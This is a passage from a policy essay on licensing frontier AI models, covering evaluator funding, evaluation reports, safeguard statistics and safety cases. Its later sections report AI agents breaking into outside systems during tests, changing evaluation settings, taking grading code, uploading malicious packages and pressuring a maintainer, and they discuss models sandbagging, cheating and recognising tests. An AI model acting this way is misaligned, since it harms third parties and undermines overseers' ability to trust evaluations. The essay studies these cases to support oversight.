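Other proposals give the power to stop a model to different bodies or attach different conditions to it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. Unlike the three bills in the table, the draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Congress gave two departments the same power, one could permit a developer to operate while the other ordered it to stop, so a licensing law would need to say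 which decision prevailed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

The leading developers have proposed their own designs. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would require models to pass an assessment by private assessors before release and would impose liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology finds two weaknesses in it. First, the assessment requirement depends on CAISI, so it would have little effect until the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Second, the blueprint says only as a general principle that developers should have no blanket protection from liability. Legislators would still have to write the rule that courts would apply, including what a victim would have to prove.

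Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act on listed violations such as a missing evaluation. The company later circulated a draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. His baseline is a government that has already used export controls for this purpose, so part of what he counts as a loss of safety could also count as a limit on arbitrary power.

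A short list of violations makes political abuse harder, but it can also leave officials unable to stop a dangerous launch. Suppose Assistant A's developer hires a qualified evaluator, files every report on time and passes every required test. A week before launch, government researchers discover that the system can break into hospital networks by a method that none of the tests covered. The developer has committed no violation, so an agency that could act only on the list would have to allow the launch. SAFE's broader power to block unacceptably dangerous models would cover this case, but "unacceptably" gives officials much more discretion. One solution is to let the agency act on an unlisted danger for a short period, perhaps 30 days, after which it would have to persuade a judge.

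### Legal limits in the United States

A president cannot create a licensing scheme alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not lawfully seize steel mills without Congress's support. A president can use an executive order to direct how federal agencies run a voluntary programme, but the order cannot by itself make it unlawful for a company to release software. Congress has, however, already authorised export controls through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets companies challenge agencies in court. A developer facing an export order therefore has fewer grounds for a challenge than one facing an ordinary refusal.

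A new statute would have to grant the licensing power in clear terms. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency could decide questions of great economic and political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. If Congress told the regulator only to "promote AI safety", a court would probably reject a compulsory licence.

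The Administrative Procedure Act would also generally require a licensing body to publish its proposed rules, consider comments and explain its decisions, and a court could overturn any decisions that were arbitrary. Those duties would prevent much of the secrecy that Conner criticises. They also take time, which partly explains why a bill might delay its main rules by 18 months. Congress could shorten the wait by writing temporary standards into the law.

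Freedom of speech is the least settled legal question. Castro's comparison between models and publications has a parallel in constitutional law, where courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that licensed films had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. Software can count as speech too. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

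The Supreme Court has not decided how far these principles protect AI models. A licence that depends on whether a system can attack a computer network should be easier to defend than one that depends on the opinions in its output. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Such a demand would be among the hardest to defend. Congress could reduce the risk by adopting the safeguards from the film case, including a short deadline for decisions and quick access to the courts.

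The Constitution also limits how much a private evaluator can decide. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought FINRA was probably using government power without enough government supervision. Assistant A's developer could bring a similar case if an IVO's verdict alone could keep Assistant A off the market. It would be safer to treat the IVO's report as evidence and leave the final decision to an official.

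That official needs a valid appointment. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that, under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. The Constitution lets the head of a department appoint junior officers but reserves the most senior posts for the president and the Senate. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court required that a presidential appointee be able to review the decisions of certain patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary would probably need a similar power to review the Under Secretary's licensing decisions. This makes it difficult to insulate the decisions completely from politics, which is one reason published criteria and access to the courts matter.

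In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a person the SEC accused of fraud had a right to a jury trial before paying a civil penalty. An AI regulator might likewise have to go to court to collect large penalties. The July version of FRONTIER allowed for this by letting the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general enforce its ordinary penalties.

### Who pays the evaluators

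A private evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a firm charges $2 million to evaluate a system and expects to do the same work for the developer in each of the next five years. If the developer would switch to another evaluator after a bad report, reporting honestly could cost the firm $10 million in fees.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of payment can matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, instead assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, while a second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced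 their emissions. Measuring pollution is simpler than evaluating an AI system, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But evaluators hired by developers would have the same incentive as auditors hired by factories, and the remedy would be easy to copy. Each developer could pay into a fund, and the licensing body could choose the evaluator and repeat a sample of its tests.

Current proposals rely more on rules than on changing who pays the evaluators. FRONTIER would have the Under Secretary set rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and revoke the licences of evaluators that break the requirements. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check whether there are enough evaluators. Disclosing payments would help outsiders spot a problem, but a developer could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

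Another objection to outside evaluators concerns confidentiality. The trade group NetChoice said that the auditing and data-sharing rules in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that preceded FRONTIER, could endanger trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A law can reduce this risk with secure rooms, limits on copying and penalties for leaks, but some risk will remain because some of the most important evidence is confidential and evaluators need to see it.

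#### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor who works inside a company can see more than someone who receives a finished report. She can watch tests while they run, notice results that the company later leaves out, and examine models that only employees use. Schiff supported the idea in September 2026, arguing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require every company to accept independent monitors.

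Two developers have already agreed to a voluntary version. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described a similar arrangement with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

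These agreements could give a licensing body much better evidence than a short test before launch, but they depend on the company's continued consent. A developer that disliked a report could decline to renew the agreement, and an assessor who knew this might soften her findings. Bank examiners do not face that problem because the law gives them access whether or not the bank wants them. SAFE would put government evaluators in a similar position. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to see its problems as the staff do. To reduce that risk, the licensing body could move its evaluators between companies every year or two and have someone else decide on the licence.

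### How many reviews, and how many people

A licensing body's workload is easy to underestimate. Suppose five developers each release six systems a year and every review takes 30 days. That makes 30 reviews and 900 review-days a year, or about 2.5 reviews open at once. If half the licences also came up for renewal each year, and each renewal took 15 days, the total would rise to 1,125 review-days, or about three reviews open at once.

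An agency with three teams could handle that average but not the busy periods. Even without renewals, if release dates fell at random through the year, more than three reviews would be open on about 24% of days. Five teams would be too few on about 4% of days. Releases may cluster more than this, because developers often hurry to answer a rival's launch. The agency would therefore need either spare capacity that looked wasteful in quiet months or the right to take longer when it was busy.

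CAISI's budget is about $15 million. Five review teams of eight people, at $400,000 per person a year in pay and overheads, would cost $16 million. That would exceed the whole budget before any spending on computing, rule-writing or incident investigations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models, began in 2023 with £100 million.

The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. On the same assumptions, half of that would pay for 125 people, leaving $50 million a year for computing and equipment. Congress would have to approve the spending separately before CAISI received any of the money.

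Private evaluators would take over some of the testing, but the government would still have to supervise them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the new Under Secretary's duties, which include setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing evaluators, deciding when to revoke their licences, reviewing the thresholds for coverage and running a confidential channel for incident reports. A small office could spend its first year on these rules alone. If it also lacked staff who could repeat an evaluator's tests, it would have little choice but to accept the results.

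Application fees could cover part of the cost. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. A fee of $1 million for each of the 30 releases would raise $30 million, twice CAISI's current budget. The agency would receive the fee whether it approved or refused the system, so it would face less pressure to approve than an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer. Some pressure would remain if the agency's budget depended on a steady flow of applications. Congress could fund a core staff from general taxation and use the fees to add reviewers as applications increased.

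## Writing and checking the developer's evaluation report

Each of these reviews starts from the developer's evaluation report. The nearest existing documents are system cards, which developers publish with new models, and the broader risk reports that some developers issue every few months. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce risk. Depending on the type of harm, 70% to 86% agreed that a risk assessment before release would be effective, and 63% to 83% said the same of outside review of a company's test procedures. These figures measure opinion, though, and fewer than 8% of the experts came from industry.

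### The version, its use and the threats

The developer should first identify what it tested. For Assistant A, that means the weights, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, the filters, the tools, and settings such as how long it may work on an answer. A reviewer can check the weights with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different code, so matching hashes show that the tested and released weights are the same. The reviewer needs access to the developer's servers to make this check. A mismatch may be innocent, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. In that case the developer should test the compressed version too.

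The system the developer tested can differ from the one it plans to release even if their weights match. Suppose the developer finishes its 2,000 test requests on 1 March and loosens a filter on 10 March because it was blocking harmless medical questions. The weights are the same, but the 2% failure rate was measured with the old filter. A reviewer can catch this by reading the dated records of changes to filters and instructions, and by sending some of the test requests to the version awaiting release.

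The report next describes the intended use: who will use the system, in which languages, through which products and with which tools. The reviewer can compare the application with the developer's advertisements and API documentation. If the developer advertises Assistant A's ability to run code and browse the web but tested it only in conversation, the results leave out much of what customers will buy. Companies that use the API can also write their own instructions for the model, so the tests should include instructions meant to weaken its refusals.

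The developer then sets out its threat models, which describe plausible routes from the system to serious harm, including who would act, what they would need, and where the system could help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers. The most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine of the 12 developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. The policies covered different threats. Meta's, for example, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research. A reviewer can look for missing threats by reading other developers' policies and recent incident reports.

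The baseline used to set a risk threshold matters as much as the list of threats. OpenAI's policy used the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for the help a model gives novices, and Google DeepMind's used a world without generative AI. A developer that instead compared its new model with rival models already on sale would find little added risk. If every developer did this, each release could look harmless while the total help available to an attacker kept growing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

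### Capability evaluations and elicitation

A model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. They can improve the prompts, provide tools, allow more time and more attempts, or train the model further so that it stops refusing. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison covered elicitation.

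The report should therefore record how many people worked on each evaluation, for how long, and with what tools and computing. Suppose Assistant A solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks after one week of this work, 35% after two weeks and 45% after four. The score was still rising when the testers stopped, so 45% is a minimum. If another month of work had left the score at 45%, the developer would have better grounds for calling 45% the system's limit.

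The software around a model can add a lot to what the model can do. A critical article, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from products such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model work with files and run programs. METR left those products out of its tests. If the article is right, a developer that tests only the bare model may greatly underestimate what users can do with it. The reviewer should at least expect tests with the best software that the developer's customers can buy.

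A model might also perform badly on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped the evaluators conclude that such behaviour was unlikely, and also exposed many cases of cheating. Such a review works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. These answers are useful evidence, but outsiders without access to the company's records have to take many of them on trust.

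#### Capabilities that are harder to measure

The best-known measure of general capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Researchers estimate how long an expert takes to do each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

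The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do almost every task in the test. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, it was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Under a licensing limit of 24 hours, the central estimate would be half the limit, but the top of the interval would be almost three times the limit.

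Choices made during the analysis also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternative curves could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed those of most other models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An increase in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

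METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could make any one model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A licensing body could reasonably use the trend to plan when it will need harder tests, but a single model's horizon is a poor basis for refusing a licence.

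In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Open-ended work is hard to measure because a computer cannot check it automatically, so someone has to judge its quality. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as borderline above its standard on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

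Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' everyday tasks are messier than METR's, so the two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing. The gap is a good reason to doubt predictions about automated research, but it is less reassuring about hacking, since an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

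When tests can't settle a question, developers have to rely on judgement. Anthropic's tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below the company's next threshold for automated research, so it asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no. Their opinion is useful because they knew the work well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. A reviewer could read their reasons and put the same question to outsiders who have used the model for similar work.

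#### A trial with 153 novices

For many threats, the important measure is how much a system helps a person, which researchers can test with a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that imitate parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the work did not know who was in which group.

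Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small for a developer to report that AI gave no help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

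Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

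People more skilled at using AI might have got more out of the models. Participants in both groups had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

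The developer of Assistant A could cite this trial to show that a model can score high on biology questions without giving much practical help in a laboratory, but not as evidence that Assistant A itself is safe. When a developer reports "no significant difference", the reviewer should ask for the interval, the smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected, and the version of the model that participants used.

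### Safeguard evaluations and their statistics

Assistant A gave harmful answers to 40 of 2,000 requests, a failure rate of 2%, but another 2,000 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.31 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 2% gives a rough 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.6%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for low rates, gives about 1.5% to 2.7%. Across many separate tests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

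The next table shows how the interval narrows as the number of requests grows. For tests with no failures, it gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

| Harmful answers | Requests | Observed rate | Rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 400 | 20,000 | 2% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | Up to 3% |
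| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | Up to 0.3% |

A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out harmful failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, a rate at which a million such requests would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. For other test sizes, dividing three by the number of requests gives the approximate failure rate that would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. To show by the same standard that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

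These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the developer wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 20 times to reach 2,000 requests. If Assistant A refuses one version of a scenario, it will probably refuse most of the other versions. If the correlation between answers within a scenario is 0.3, the 2,000 requests contain about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.9% to 4.3%. The reviewer should therefore ask how many separate scenarios there were.

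The interval does not account for grading errors. Developers often use another AI model to decide which answers are harmful. If this grader detects only 80% of the harmful answers, the 40 it found correspond to about 50 real failures, or 2.5%. A reviewer can estimate the detection rate by having experts grade a random sample of answers, including many that the grader marked harmless.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because some users would run into the same refusal every time while others would learn from each refusal. The developer should therefore report the share of determined testers who eventually succeed and how long they take. It should also say how much the 40 harmful answers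 would help an attacker. If 38 of them repeat facts from an encyclopedia and two contain working attack code, the reviewer can learn little about the danger from the overall rate.

Developers' 2026 system cards report that some models recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs of this than before, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, and its failure rate in the test would then be a poor guide, however large the sample. The developer should report any evidence that the model recognises tests, and treat good results with more caution where this is common.

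### The argument for acceptable risk

After the tests, the developer has to estimate the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place, say how uncertain the estimate is, and explain why the risk is acceptable. In its June framework, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to follow most of this reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information.

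The developer can organise the reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A test result belongs in a safety case only if the developer can say which claim it supports.

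Suppose the developer's main claim is that Assistant A does not create an unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. Its argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What the reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A cannot carry out a serious attack on its own | Hacking tests on an isolated network | Was the score still rising when the testers stopped? |
| Filters and refusals block most requests for help | 40 failures in 2,000 requests | Did testers disguise requests and keep trying? |
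| The developer will notice most of the users who get through | A trial with simulated attackers | Do the same tricks fool both the filter and the monitoring? |
| The tested system is the one for release | Hashes and dated records of changes | Did anything change after the tests? |

Laying out the argument like this makes hidden assumptions easier to find. Suppose the filter misses 2% of harmful requests and the monitoring misses 10%. The developer might multiply the two and conclude that only 0.2% get past both. But a request written in an unusual code might get past both for the same reason. If the monitoring misses half of the requests that get past the filter, 1% of harmful requests get past both, five times the developer's figure. The reviewer should ask for a test of the two safeguards together.

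A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. AI developers have a similar incentive to assume their system is safe, because they usually write the safety case when they are ready to launch. A licensing body could assign one reviewer to write the strongest case against approval, using the same evidence.

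The method works better for some threats than for others. Testers can try out a system's hacking skills directly, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues that talk of auditing safety cases is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted. She adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. This is a serious objection to treating a safety case as proof, but it also favours requiring one, since a developer that has to write down its claims at least gives outsiders something definite to challenge. Where no good measurement exists, the developer should say so instead of substituting a test of something else.

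Reviewers can accept a report's conclusion but reject part of the reasoning behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That disagreement would matter in a licensing scheme if crossing the threshold triggered further tests or stronger security. A reviewer should therefore give a verdict on each claim as well as on the whole report.

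### What an independent evaluator can reproduce

How much a reviewer can check depends on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find weak reasoning and missing evidence, but they cannot discover that a test result is wrong because they have no access to the data behind it.

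METR had much more access for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public could see little of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. A licensing body would need to see the unredacted evidence to tell whether it agreed with the evaluator.

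Safeguard tests are among the easiest to repeat. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 new requests of the same kind as the developer's and decides to challenge the reported harmful-answer rate of 2% if Assistant A gives nine or more harmful answers. If the true rate is 2%, Assistant A will give four on average, and the evaluator will raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 6%, it will give 12 on average, and the evaluator will detect the problem about 85% of the time. The evaluator would usually miss a true rate of 3%. A small repeat is therefore a good check against careless or dishonest reporting, but it can't measure the rate precisely.

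The evaluator should write at least some of the requests without showing them to the developer, who could otherwise train Assistant A to refuse those particular requests. Having the original requests and answers also helps, because the evaluator can then regrade the answers and check whether the new requests are harder.

Some evidence is too slow or expensive to reproduce. The Hong trial ran for eight weeks, so a reviewer with 30 days could not repeat it. The reviewer could instead check that the researchers published their main measure of success before they saw the results, recalculate the statistics from the raw data, and read a sample of the participants' conversations with the models. Elicitation is partly reproducible. An evaluator who gets a much higher score in one week than the developer got in a month has shown that the developer's effort was inadequate. Failing to get a higher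 score is weaker evidence that the effort was adequate, because both may have missed the same technique.

Shared standards would make reports easier to compare. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes two early standards, STREAM for reporting evaluations and AEF-1 for third-party evaluations. A licensing body would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but standard reporting would stop developers from leaving out basic facts, such as the number of attempts they allowed.

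### When testing causes harm

Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities can cause real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

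Other developers had similar problems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

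Testing by a government body carries the same danger. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

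Testers therefore cannot rely on instructions to keep a model inside a test. They need technical barriers, and should confirm that these work before the test starts. For example, someone can try to reach an outside website from the test computer, which takes a few minutes and could reveal a mistaken internet connection like the one in Anthropic's tests. The evaluation report should describe the barriers, the passwords and accounts the model could use, the records testers kept, and who had authority to stop the test. Under strict isolation, a system may perform worse than it would for a real attacker because it has no internet access. Testers can partly make up for this by building copies of websites and company networks inside the isolated environment.

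An escape during testing also affects the results. If Assistant A obtained the grading code for a hacking test, its score might reflect knowledge of the answers as well as skill at hacking. The developer should discard or repeat the affected tests. But the escape is strong evidence of the system's capability and of how it behaves under pressure to succeed, so the developer should include it in the report even if nobody outside the company noticed.

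Evaluators also have to protect the systems they test from thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders. In March someone stole a key to its account for public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May attackers probed its computers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. A version of Assistant A without its safeguards would be far more valuable to thieves, and Anthropic's framework would require evaluators with that kind of access to have correspondingly strong security. Testing on the developer's own computers avoids sending out extra copies of the system, but may let the developer see which tests the evaluator runs.

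## Granting the licence: standard of proof, conditions and staged release

### The burden and standard of proof

After checking the evaluation report, the licensing body has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the rules allow Assistant A to give harmful answers to at most 2.5% of test requests, and the developer measured 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 2.7%. The developer fails if it has to prove that the true rate is within the limit, because the rate could be as high as 2.7%. But if the licensing body has to prove that the rate is over the limit, it cannot refuse the licence, because the rate could be as low as 1.5%.

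The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. A developer that bears it gains by collecting more evidence. The same 2% result from 20,000 requests would narrow the interval to between 1.8% and 2.2%, and Assistant A would pass. If the licensing body bore the burden, the developer would do better to send only 200 requests, because four harmful answers would then be compatible with any rate from 0.8% to 5%, which is too wide a range to prove that the system fails. The developer also controls the system and most of the records, so it should normally bear the burden. American courts might object to this if they treated AI models as speech, since the Supreme Court put the burden on the government when a state licensed films.

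The standard of proof is how sure the licensing body has to be. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 requests without a failure at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%. Meeting the higher standard takes little extra effort when a computer can run the tests, but much more for an eight-week trial with human participants. It makes sense to raise the standard with the severity of the harm. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly requires more evidence for riskier AI pilots under its supervision, and is less willing to test uses whose harm would be hard to undo.

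When the evidence remains uncertain, the licensing body can ask for more tests, refuse the licence, or permit a limited release. Suppose another month of testing has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage. The tests would save $100 million on average, enough to justify a delay that costs users $50 million. If the chance were 0.1%, the average saving would be only $10 million, less than the cost of the delay. Often nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. A limited release is then attractive because some users get the benefits while the developer collects more evidence.

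### What risk is acceptable

An absolute standard sets a maximum risk that applies regardless of what else is on the market. It treats developers alike, but it can exclude a system that adds almost no risk. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same attack instructions as Assistant A, refusing Assistant A a licence protects very few people.

A relative standard avoids this by comparing the new system with existing ones, but the total risk can grow with each release. If each new system may be 10% riskier than the last, the fifth could be 61% riskier than the original. The licensing body can prevent this by comparing every system with a fixed baseline.

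The comparison can also be with people. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has a contract with the state that measures the AI against physicians' decisions. The state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although the parties had signed it in October 2025. Comparing the AI with physicians is a fair test for renewals, because physicians do the same job and also make mistakes. A comparison with people would be little use for a system that can find software flaws faster than any human team.

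The licensing body could also weigh risks against benefits, as the FDA does with drugs. Doctronic makes this kind of argument in its proposal, saying that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that patients who struggle to get prescription renewals may stop taking their medicine. Refusing permission could therefore harm patients too. Weighing benefits is easier to defend in medicine than for a frontier model, because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. The victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that the attacker used. The licensing body could sensibly set an absolute limit for catastrophic harms and weigh ordinary harms against benefits.

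### When the deadline passes

OpenAI's June blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, within a period set by law. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The public would then lose the evaluation and the developer's published response to it, though CAISI could not have blocked the release in any case. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

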